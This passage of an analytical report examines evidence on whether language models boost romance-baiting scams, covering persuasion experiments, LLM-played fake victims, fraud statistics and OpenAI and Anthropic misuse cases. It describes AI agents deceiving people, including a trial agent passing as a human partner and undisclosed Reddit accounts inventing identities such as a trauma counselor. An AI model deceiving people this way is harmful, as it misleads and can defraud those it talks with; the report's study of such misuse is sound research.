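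A week is much shorter than many romance scams, but the researchers point out that the Line stage often has to produce only enough trust for a handover to senior staff. The four-day and seven-day schedules at some compounds support this point. The researchers also argue that a university sample is more digitally literate than typical victims, so an agent that deceived these people might deceive others more easily. This argument is less convincing, because people close to a university are probably also more willing to trust a university study.

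Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That bias could make the clues seem obvious afterward, but it can't explain the participants' accuracy, because people who were only guessing would get at least 20 of 22 right about once in 16,500 tries. The chats must have contained real clues, which most participants overlooked or explained away while they had no reason to look for an AI. The few who became suspicious mostly accepted a simple excuse. Real targets who have heard about chatbot scams might be harder to reassure, so the AI's advantage could shrink as the public learns about these scams.

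The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, with the older GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. It made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself again. Today's models are much stronger and would probably make fewer such mistakes in a repeat of the trial. That is a reason to expect an automated operator to perform better now than it did in the trial, but it doesn't show that more syndicates are using one.

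### Clicks, donations and opinions

Larger experiments have compared models with more skilled people, but at tasks less similar to romance baiting. In an early one, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails and 54% for emails by human experts. It was also 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before they were sent.

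The AI system got no more clicks than the experts, but it needed much less labor. The researchers calculated that this could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable. In the terms used for compounds, that is task uplift. The match with the experts is rough. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, and chance could hide a true difference of more than 25 percentage points. Clicking a link also takes only a second and doesn't require lasting trust.

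Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured donations of real money in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. In text chats with a median length of ten minutes, either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 encouraged participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

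The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of almost 15 pence is much more certain. Part of it came from the share of people who gave something, which was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the rest came from larger gifts by those who gave. If fraud worked the same way, a more persuasive model would raise both the share of targets who pay and the average amount they lose.

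Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the donations were fractions of a pound and may not generalize to real decisions about giving. Generalizing to fraud is a bigger leap, because victims hand over savings and expect to get them back with a profit. The donors were also giving away money they had just received from the researchers, to a cause that most people already know and like.

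The same team ran three experiments on political opinions, in which the AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, canvassers and championship debaters. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved its partners' views by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. The researchers then coached the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, still about 4 less than the AI's.

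The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. They think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

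This restriction matters for scams because a new romantic partner who answered every text with 300 words in under a second would seem very odd. Romance baiting therefore gives a model little chance to use its main advantage in these debates. But even at human speed, the AI was about twice as persuasive as the members of the public, who are probably a closer match for compound operators than debating champions are. Fast, fact-filled answers would also suit an investment chat group, where members expect a supposed expert to have many figures ready.

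The design put human persuaders at another disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. Operators in scam compounds do paste in prepared answers, so the AI's lead in speed would be smaller against operators using scripts and machine translation.

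### Eight weeks with little effect

A much longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), seems to point the other way. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. By the end it had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. That conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

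The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to bring up economic policy, which most people presumably rarely do. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people must listen to a persuasive AI probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone to have such a conversation. Their results fit this explanation, since openly persuasive AI worked well once people were talking to it.

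A scammer is in a better position than the covert chatbot. The scammer chooses when to mention investments and can return to them every day, and the relationship gives the target a reason to keep listening. The eight-week result is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be late in the Line stage. It is more relevant to the Hook, when the target can just ignore the message.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate the same two steps for voters, who must receive a message and then accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though chatbot conversations cost almost nothing,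 because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon concludes that getting attention is harder than persuading. A compound's greetings cost less than campaign advertising, but even at Shunda Park's minimum reply rate, 95 of every 100 recipients could ignore them.

The persuasion studies also differ on how long the effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. On political questions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This decline would matter less to a scammer than to a political party that needs people to remember its arguments on election day. The scammer needs the target to stay convinced only until the transfer goes through, and can keep writing until then.

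A change of opinion doesn't reliably lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in their earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated. Packing a conversation with information changed people's minds but was less effective at getting them to act. This is a reason to interpret the seven-day trial cautiously, since its evidence is stronger for trust than for compliance.

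Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the models' success in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is a serious objection for politics, because campaigns have had access to the same models and strong reasons to use them. It is a weaker objection for fraud, because syndicates hide their methods and outsiders could not easily tell an operation whose workers had become twice as persuasive from one that had hired more of them.

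According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for a study by running undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's human users, and that some of them invented identities, such as a trauma counselor. Scammers routinely use false identities, but a laboratory would seldom allow them, so ordinary experiments may understate how much a model can help a scam. However, people go to that forum to hear arguments against their own views, so the AI accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention.

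### The trial that is missing

Researchers could improve on the seven-day trial without harming anyone. They could assign each of several hundred volunteers to one of three partners: a person with a playbook and a translation program, the same person with a language model added, or a model working alone. Each partner would promote the same app, and the researchers would time the work. Such a trial could measure task uplift fairly well, but it couldn't show how many more people would lose their savings, because the volunteers wouldn't be risking their own money.

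To measure outcome uplift directly, researchers would have to randomly assign working operators to use a model or work without one, then compare how much money each group took. The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that 10% of targets who reach the point of trust normally pay, as in the illustrative month described earlier, and that a model raises this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 1,770 trusting targets in each group. Around 400 people across both groups would pay, losing about $2 million in total at $5,000 each.

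No ethics board could approve an experiment on the victims of a real scam. The victims couldn't consent, because asking them would reveal the fraud, and the researchers would be helping to steal from them. The board that reviewed the seven-day trial allowed the deception provided that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, and that participants learned the truth at the end and could have their data deleted. The Zurich experiment risked only changing people's opinions, yet Reddit's chief legal officer still called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the paper was withdrawn.

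The operators would also need protection. Many are captives who can't refuse when a manager asks them to take part in an experiment. If the model did help, the operators without it would miss their quotas more often, and in many compounds supervisors would beat them for it.

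## Conversations with scammers and statistics on losses

Because researchers can't experiment on real victims, they invent victims and wait for scammers to approach them. Scambaiters, who keep fraudsters talking on camera for entertainment, already do this by hand. But romance baiting takes weeks, and nobody has time to keep up hundreds of friendly conversations for that long, so researchers now have language models play the victims. The transcripts show what scammers write, without relying on survivors' memories or on victims' decisions to report the crime.

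### Chatterbox

Spokoyny and colleagues built such a system, called Chatterbox, at the University of California, San Diego, and ran it from July 7 to August 25, 2025. They invented 37 Americans in their thirties to seventies, each with a job, a family, hobbies and a set of generated selfies. They gave them accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, two social networks where the researchers had seen many scammers during trials. Software liked and reposted popular content to make the accounts look active, but the fake victims never wrote to anyone first. When a stranger wrote, a researcher judged whether the message looked like the start of a scam and chose a stock greeting in reply. A language model then continued the conversation while a person checked its work.

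OpenAI's models and Llama 3 often refused to give out personal details or wrote at unnatural length, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The newer open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 followed the instructions better and sounded more natural.

Over seven weeks, 4,725 accounts contacted the fake victims, and Chatterbox held conversations with 568 of those accounts. The scammers sent about two messages for every reply they got. In 63% of the conversations they asked to move to another app, most often WhatsApp, and about a third of the conversations moved. Spokoyny and colleagues say in one passage that the request typically came after 11 messages, and in another that it came after 24. Conversations that moved had a median length of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for those that stayed on one network.

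Scammers who gave a crypto address or a payment account typically did so after 70 messages or more. Only 3% of conversations produced a crypto address, and the fake victims never paid, so the transcripts cover the Hook and the early Line much better than the Sinker. The 568 accounts may also belong to far fewer scammers, since one operator can run dozens of profiles.

Other automated victims have had much shorter conversations. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that had 2,638 engagements with scammers over five months. These contained 18,797 messages, or about seven each, which is too few for much trust to develop.

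### "Still humans on the other end"

Ariana Mirian, a security researcher, presented a larger set of conversations in August 2026 at BSides Las Vegas, a hacker conference. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reports that she and her colleagues had tracked more than 1,000 conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. They included job scams, sympathy scams and romance scams as well as romance baiting. In about two-thirds of the conversations, the scammer wanted to switch platforms, typically after about 25 exchanges. The request for money came after about 60 exchanges.

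Mirian told the audience that scammers were not using AI very much: "For the most part, it's still humans on the other end." Some voice files may have been AI-generated, but most of the images and videos were real ones the scammers had stolen.

Her results don't independently confirm Chatterbox's. According to *BeeSafe AI*, a profile of her company by the startup investor Y Combinator, Mirian founded it with Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, Chatterbox's two lead authors. Her talk had the same main title as the paper, and the 2026 conversations may include those from 2025. But she had no commercial reason to play down AI. BeeSafe sells information about scammers to banks, and it warns in its marketing that attackers now use AI to manipulate people over long periods. Her judgment is more believable because it goes against that sales pitch.

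How she reached it is much less clear. Neither SC Media's report nor the abstract in the program of BSides Las Vegas (2026) describes a test for AI-written text. The Chatterbox paper doesn't either, and its evidence about scammers' AI use consists of a few examples. One scammer sent a fake victim a request in Chinese to improve a sentence about sincere communication, apparently a chatbot prompt pasted into the wrong window. Two other conversations contained AI-generated voice clips of Elon Musk.

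Some details suggest that people were writing. A scammer trying to please a baseball fan from Baltimore brought up the Ravens, who play football, a mistake a language model probably would not have made. Most scammers also asked questions at some point to test whether the target was real. Nigerian scammers use the code word "alaye" to recognize one another and avoid wasting effort, and one message containing it complained that time spent on the target cost money. By Herley's reasoning, scammers for whom conversation was almost free would care less about wasted time. But another message contained the code word in the middle of a smooth paragraph about messaging apps, which reads like a chatbot's draft with one word added.

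The timing of the scammers' messages is only weak evidence that people wrote them. The scammers wrote little in the early morning and most in the afternoon, as office workers would. But the fake victims also kept regular sleeping hours, so an automated scammer that only answered messages would have shown a similar pattern.

The impression that someone is human is weak evidence that they are. The scammers in these conversations regularly check for fakes, yet many chatted with a language model for days. Mirian's team, however, could compare hundreds of conversations side by side, which should make an automated scammer's repeated habits easier to notice.

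### Why insiders and outsiders disagree

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. The contrast with Mirian's account is harder to explain because her conversations took place later. The insiders were describing 2024 and 2025, so if AI use had kept growing, her conversations should have contained more of it.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "using AI." The insiders mostly described operators who had ChatGPT translate messages or polish their tone, and none described a model that ran the whole Line stage alone. Mirian was apparently describing who or what ran the conversation, and a human still runs it when ChatGPT only translates or edits. Both accounts can therefore be right, and together they suggest that most operators use models as writing aids.

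The misplaced Chinese request fits this explanation but can't show how common the practice is. Suppose an operator who uses a chatbot for every message pastes the wrong text once in 20,000 messages (an invented rate). If every operator worked this way, the scammers' 21,096 messages in the Chatterbox data would contain about one such slip. A smaller number of more careless users could also have produced that one slip. Software that translates inside the chat window would prevent this kind of slip.

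Mirian also found that scammers never wanted a live voice conversation, which SC Media attributes partly to poor English. If that is the reason, a scammer who writes English for a week but can't speak it must be getting help, which could come from a chatbot, Google Translate or a playbook. This again supports some use of tools but doesn't show which ones.

Differences between the samples probably matter too. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people from Southeast Asian compounds. Spokoyny and colleagues' fake victims attracted anyone who targeted Americans on certain social networks, including Nigerian fraudsters, people posing as Elon Musk and people announcing fake prizes. English is Nigeria's official language, so many scammers there need translation less. Spokoyny and colleagues don't estimate how many of their 568 accounts belonged to compounds. If the share was small, their transcripts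 provide little evidence about how compounds work.

Software probably can't reliably pick out the AI-written messages in these conversations. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, and they need a fair amount of text. A message like "Good morning, did you sleep well?" is too short, and a person or a model could write it identically. Pasted scripts and machine translation also make detection harder because neither reads like ordinary typing.

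A weak detector could still be useful for a large collection of messages. For example, a detector might flag 60% of AI-written messages but also 40% of human ones, and a group of operators might use a model for one message in five. In a conversation with 30 messages from the scammer, the detector would flag 13 on average, compared with 12 if a person had written everything. Chance alone often moves the count by two or three, so a single conversation would not reveal whether the operators used a model. Across 21,096 messages, the detector would flag about 9,280 instead of 8,440, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

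The calculation works only if the detector wrongly flags 40% of human-written scam messages. If that rate were 44%, the detector would flag the same 9,280 messages without any AI use. To check the rate, researchers would have to measure it on scam chats from before November 2022, including chats full of pasted scripts and translated text.

### AI-written spam and phishing

Estimates of AI use are more common for email. ScamVerify, a company that sells scam checks, says AI-generated phishing made up about 4% of detected attacks in 2023 and 56% by 2026. It credits the 2023 figure to the security company SlashNext. The page is not a careful source, since it also presents the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 figure for total fraud losses, $12.5 billion, as the figure for 2025.

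Such shares mean little without the detector's error rates. If p is the true share of AI-written emails, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human emails it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f, which gives p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written emails. If it also wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones, a flagged share of 56% implies a true share of about 60%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the true share is about 51%. False alarms matter far more when AI use is rare. With a 4% false-alarm rate, the 4% of emails flagged in 2023 could all have been written by people. A rise from 4% to 56% would still reflect a real increase in AI use if the same detector had produced both figures from similar emails, but different companies use different detectors and see different mail.

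Even a perfect count of AI-written email would be a poor guide to AI use in long chats. A sender can write one phishing email and send it to a million people, so one heavy user of AI can shift the overall percentage. Phishing emails are also usually longer than chat messages, which makes AI writing easier to detect, and the sender can let a model write the whole email without having to keep up a relationship afterward. In one chat, an operator in a compound may paste a greeting from the playbook, type a joke and then ask ChatGPT about cryptocurrency. AI could have written only 10% of the messages in that chat even though the operator uses it every day.

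### Reported losses

If models greatly increased what scammers earn, the effect might appear in national statistics. The FBI's complaint center received more than a million complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that losses rose 26% in a year and complaints rose from 859,532.

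The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, counts fraud losses separately from the FBI. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) gives losses of $15.9 billion for 2025 and a rise in fraud reports from 2.6 million to about 3 million. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some losses twice, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies.

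In both sets of figures, more than half of the growth in reported losses came from additional reports. The FTC's total rose by 27%, from $12.5 billion, while the average loss per report rose by about 10%. The FBI's average loss per complaint rose by at most 8%. The number of reports can rise because there is more fraud or because more victims report it.

The FTC's totals for fraud losses began rising steeply well before ChatGPT. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives an increase of 558% in the five years to 2024, which implies losses of about $1.9 billion in 2019. The Daily Hodl (2026), quoting FTC testimony to Congress, puts the increase from 2020 to 2025 at nearly 430%, which implies about $3 billion in 2020. Losses therefore grew by almost 60% between 2019 and 2020, before chatbots could hold long conversations. They grew by an average of 43% a year from 2020 to 2024, and by 27% in 2025.

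The dollar increase in losses in 2025 was three times the increase in 2020, so a graph of total losses looks much more alarming after ChatGPT's release than a graph of growth rates does. The average for 2020 to 2024 combines the periods before and after November 2022, so it doesn't show how they differed. But these figures show no sign that growth sped up once compounds had adopted language models.

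Growth also slowed in losses more closely tied to romance baiting. Victims reported $9.3 billion in cryptocurrency losses to the FBI for 2024, 66% more than the year before, according to *BTCScamFinder* (Ghalansouii, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a smaller rise of 22% in 2025, to $11.4 billion. The US Treasury's estimate of American losses to scams based in Southeast Asia also rose by 66% in 2024, to at least $10 billion, according to Frank on Fraud. The State Department's initial estimate for 2025 is 25% higher, at $12.5 billion. Because both sets of figures rose by 66% in 2024, they may rely on some of the same complaints and are probably not independent evidence of the slowdown.

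Slower growth in losses doesn't prove that AI made no difference, because losses might have grown even more slowly, or fallen, without it. Governments were raiding compounds and seizing assets in late 2025, and the FBI was contacting people while scammers were still defrauding them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that this FBI program, Operation Level Up, had notified more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million. Such a program can lower losses and still raise the number of complaints, if the people it contacts then file complaints.

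Other causes would raise the totals even without language models. Syndicates opened new compounds and put more people to work. Rising crypto prices make promises of quick profits easier to believe and increase the dollar value of coins that victims already own. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, so a new source can add losses that earlier totals missed.

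Small changes in the share of victims who report also have large effects on reported losses. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If the share rose from 4% to 5%, reported losses would rise by 25% with no increase in fraud, almost as much as they rose in 2025.

A general improvement in scammers' writing doesn't obviously explain the age of victims either. AARP, an organization for older Americans, reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60% in 2025 to $7.7 billion. That increase accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the FBI's total. Scammers may have aimed more at retirement savings, with or without AI, or older victims may have become more willing to report.

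Blockchain estimates avoid the reporting problem because they start from payments. The best-known estimate for romance baiting, from a 2024 paper by John Griffin and Kevin Mei, is $75 billion since 2020. Spokoyny and colleagues describe this sum as victims' direct losses, while Gressel and colleagues describe it as stolen money that criminals laundered. The two amounts can differ because money from other crimes may pass through the same wallets. The paper appeared only 15 months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the period it covers came before that release. We also can't tell from a single total how much language models added to it.

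### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. There is no count for earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend.

Analysts labeled a complaint as AI-related only when the person filing it mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. Within investment fraud, these complaints accounted for $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses. The FBI takes the gap to show that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the figures would be the same if scammers had used AI in only 7% of investment fraud by value and every victim had noticed.

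Victims of romance baiting can rarely tell whether AI helped write a message. A badly made face-swap on a video call is much easier to notice, so complaints labeled as involving AI probably overrepresent fake faces and voices and omit most cases in which scammers used AI to write messages.

The label can also produce false positives, so SecureWorld is wrong to call the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Many scammers advertise AI as the investment. One scammer told a Chatterbox victim to open an "AI account" to profit from AI trading analysis. A real victim of that offer would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if a person had typed all of the scammer's messages.

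People also suspect AI where there is none. Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested how 4,100 US adults responded to recordings and transcripts of scam calls. According to their abstract in the BSides Las Vegas program, participants recognized human voices as human only 24% to 45% of the time. As more people hear about AI scams, such mistakes could increase the FBI's count even if scammers' methods stayed the same.

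Estimates that try to correct for unreported fraud have the same problems. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. That is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, the same factor the federation uses to scale up losses from all online crime to $148.2 billion. Multiplying may help account for victims who never filed a complaint, but it doesn't help identify which complaints involved AI.

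### Do AI-linked scams earn more?

According to a widely quoted claim, scams with links to AI earn several times as much as other scams. That may not mean AI multiplies a scammer's income, though people often take it that way. The scammers who pay for AI may have been richer to begin with, as with the buyers of 007TG's software whom TRM Labs traced.

The resulting gap can be large even if AI tools have no effect on anyone's takings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 big scam networks take in $3 million each and 90 small ones take in $500,000 each, with or without the tools. If eight of the big networks and ten of the small ones buy the tools, the buyers average $1.61 million, almost three times the others' average of $561,000.

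Tracing payments can widen the gap further. A big network uses more wallets and makes more payments, so an analyst is more likely to find a payment to an AI vendor. A small gang that relies on the free version of ChatGPT makes no such payment, so the analyst puts it in the group "without AI".

In the FBI's figures, complaints that mention AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. But investment fraud made up 71% of the losses in the AI group and only 41% of all losses, and victims lose more to it than to most other fraud. Comparing only investment complaints would remove some of this difference. Even then, people who have lost their life savings have more reason to find out how the scammers did it, so they are more likely to mention AI when they report the crime.

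## What AI companies find on their own services

Unlike victims, blockchain analysts and the FBI, the company that runs a chatbot can see what scam operators ask it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several cases in which they found scammers on their services and banned them. These cases are the best direct evidence of what scammers ask models to do. They are much weaker evidence of how much the help is worth, because victims pay outside these services, where the companies can't see the payments.

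### How a company finds scammers

Outsiders often give AI companies their first lead on a scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case in which the lead came from WhatsApp. An independent researcher pointed Anthropic to a bot for romance scammers, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A messaging company can detect an account that writes to hundreds of strangers, and its users report scams, so it may notice a scam network well before the AI company does.

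AI companies also look for scammers on their own services, but they can rarely identify one from a single request. OpenAI places many scammers' requests in a "gray zone" because honest people also ask ChatGPT to translate a message or build a website. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a talk for the company's online forum, the investigator Jack Stubbs said his team therefore looks for patterns of behavior, partly by using OpenAI's own models. For example, a request to translate "Did you sleep well?" is ordinary, but an account is suspicious if it translates that message for 30 different people and a week later translates the same gold-trading tip for all of them.

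After finding one account, investigators look for others connected to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case involving virus research in which the company traced a user's logins to internet proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

Some operators are easy to catch. In one Cambodian network, a few users told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, and a user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The published cases probably overrepresent careless people like these. They may also overrepresent operations that use a chatbot for office work, since an account that writes both dormitory rosters and love letters looks much more suspicious than one that writes only love letters.

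An AI company's view of a scam depends on what operators paste into its service. An operator who wants translation in both directions has to paste in the target's messages too, so the company's investigators can sometimes watch a target become suspicious. They don't see messages the operator writes without the model or copies from a playbook, and they can rarely tell whether a payment went through. If the operator uses another vendor's software that runs on the company's model, the company may see only the vendor's account.

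OpenAI has twice seen a scam from the target's side, when bulk text messages from operations probably in Cambodia happened to reach its investigators. In one case, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written the first text, but its models did not seem to have written the routine WhatsApp messages that followed. Another company's model might have written them, but more likely the operation kept using its stock messages and turned to ChatGPT when those didn't fit.

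### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's earliest scam case, described in *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), involved a network that seemed to operate from Cambodia and worked mainly in Chinese. Its operators had ChatGPT write public comments, often about golf, under social media posts by men over 40, many of them in medical professions. More often, they had it translate private chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman and supplied her job, education and hobbies.

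OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned. It saw many scam attempts fail. Some targets called the operator a scammer or asked to be left alone, and some of the public comments drew no response. Other chats mentioned single transactions worth thousands of dollars, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the scammers succeeded at least sometimes, although it couldn't see any payments.

In June 2025 OpenAI described "Wrong Number", a task scam that also probably came from Cambodia. Most of the requests to ChatGPT were for translation between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Better translation might matter most in operations like this, because few compounds could find captives who speak all of these languages. But OpenAI doesn't compare ChatGPT's translations with those of older programs. Its evidence of harm came from complaints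 on other websites and from chats in which supposed employees demanded their money back. The company said it had a limited view of the network's reach.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp groups where about six accounts seemed to be discussing their investments. The scammers had written the discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block. Another operation used ChatGPT to write biographies of invented investment experts and continue chats in their voices. A Nigerian operation asked how to reach wealthy Latin Americans with social media ads. At a scam center in Myanmar, staff used ChatGPT to organize schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. Some operators there also asked what penalties online scammers face. OpenAI gives no number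 of victims or total losses for any of these networks.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds two more Cambodian cases. The first, which the company calls "Date Bait", is the most automated of its scam cases. The scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies generated through OpenAI's API. The scammers then handed each man to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The mentors also used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, so the model helped even when the scammers were taking the money, although a person was still in charge.

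Managers in "Date Bait" also used ChatGPT to analyze accounts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produce daily reports that included how much they hoped to take from each victim in a final payment.

OpenAI first says the "Date Bait" scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Later it says more cautiously that the scammers' own messages suggest they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, which it could not verify. If both descriptions are right, the average victim lost fairly little. Takings of $2,000 to $9,000 a day from 200 to 900 victims a month come to between about $70 and $1,350 per victim, well below the 2023 average for a single transfer in romance baiting. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At roughly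 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, that is only about $1,200, which is within that range.

The second case, "False Witness", was a recovery scam. The scammers invented at least six law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint center. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also used it to make fake bar association cards. Their messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI again could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms publicly warned about the scam. These warnings are outside evidence that it reached people, but they don't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

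In July 2026, OpenAI published a report on the network around Poipet, a case that began with WhatsApp's lead. The network combined investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams. Besides writing and translating messages, its members made images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' communications that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. It found mentions of victims losing thousands of dollars but could not confirm them, and it does not know the total losses.

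The Poipet accounts also contain evidence about the workers. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. They kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and in some conversations they mentioned what appeared to be detention and escape attempts. OpenAI can't tell from this whether any particular person was a captive, but the evidence comes from the operation itself, so it doesn't depend on what survivors remember or are willing to tell.

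### What the scammers mostly wanted

Translation was the main use, or among the main ones, in four of OpenAI's six accounts: the first romance network, "Wrong Number", the October cases and "False Witness". The company doesn't rank the uses in "Date Bait" or Poipet, and it gives no percentages for any case. Translation's true share may be higher than these cases suggest, because a scammer who only translates friendly messages is hard to tell from an honest user. The frequent use of translation matches the insiders' descriptions of daily work in the compounds. It doesn't show how much the models helped, since the operators could have translated the same messages with an older program.

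The cases in Myanmar, in "Date Bait" and around Poipet also include office work, so managers and clerks evidently use ChatGPT too. The labor limit calculated earlier assumed that a model speeds up only the operators, so it may be somewhat too low. None of the cases shows how many hours ChatGPT saves managers and clerks.

From cases like these, OpenAI concluded in 2025 that scammers mostly add AI to their existing methods to work faster and on a larger scale. In February 2026 it added that how a scam reaches people matters a great deal to its success, however much AI the scammers use. Its main example is "Date Bait", where it believes targeted ads were a key reason people engaged. It gives no figures for clicks, ad spending or the number of men who went on to pay. ChatGPT also wrote the text for the ads, and the ads led to an AI chatbot, so we can't separate the effect of advertising from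 that of AI in this case.

OpenAI also reports that some AI-written social media posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posts came from a political influence campaign, not a scam. AI text therefore doesn't guarantee an audience, but because every post in the batch was AI-written, the comparison can't show how posts written by people would have done. Views are also only the first step in a scam. In the takings formula, advertising mainly determines the number of contacts, and a model could still raise the share of those contacts who come to trust the scammer. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams.

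Both conclusions suit OpenAI. If scammers use ChatGPT only to speed up old tricks, it adds less to the harm, and if ads drive the results, more of the responsibility falls on the platforms that sell them. Independent evidence still makes the conclusion about playbooks believable. Gressel and colleagues heard much the same from insiders, and the leaked manuals show that the methods are older than ChatGPT. The conclusion about distribution has less support, although research on political persuasion also suggests that getting people's attention is harder than changing their minds. OpenAI has also published some unflattering details, including that one of its paying API customers was helping to run "Date Bait".

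Anthropic uses much stronger language about similar evidence. It calls the romance-scam bot it reported "a concerning evolution" and writes that AI can "dramatically lower barriers" to this kind of manipulation. Anthropic has an interest too, since a company known for its work on safety looks good when it catches serious threats. Neither company measured what the scammers could have done without its model.

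### Bots for scammers and bots for dating

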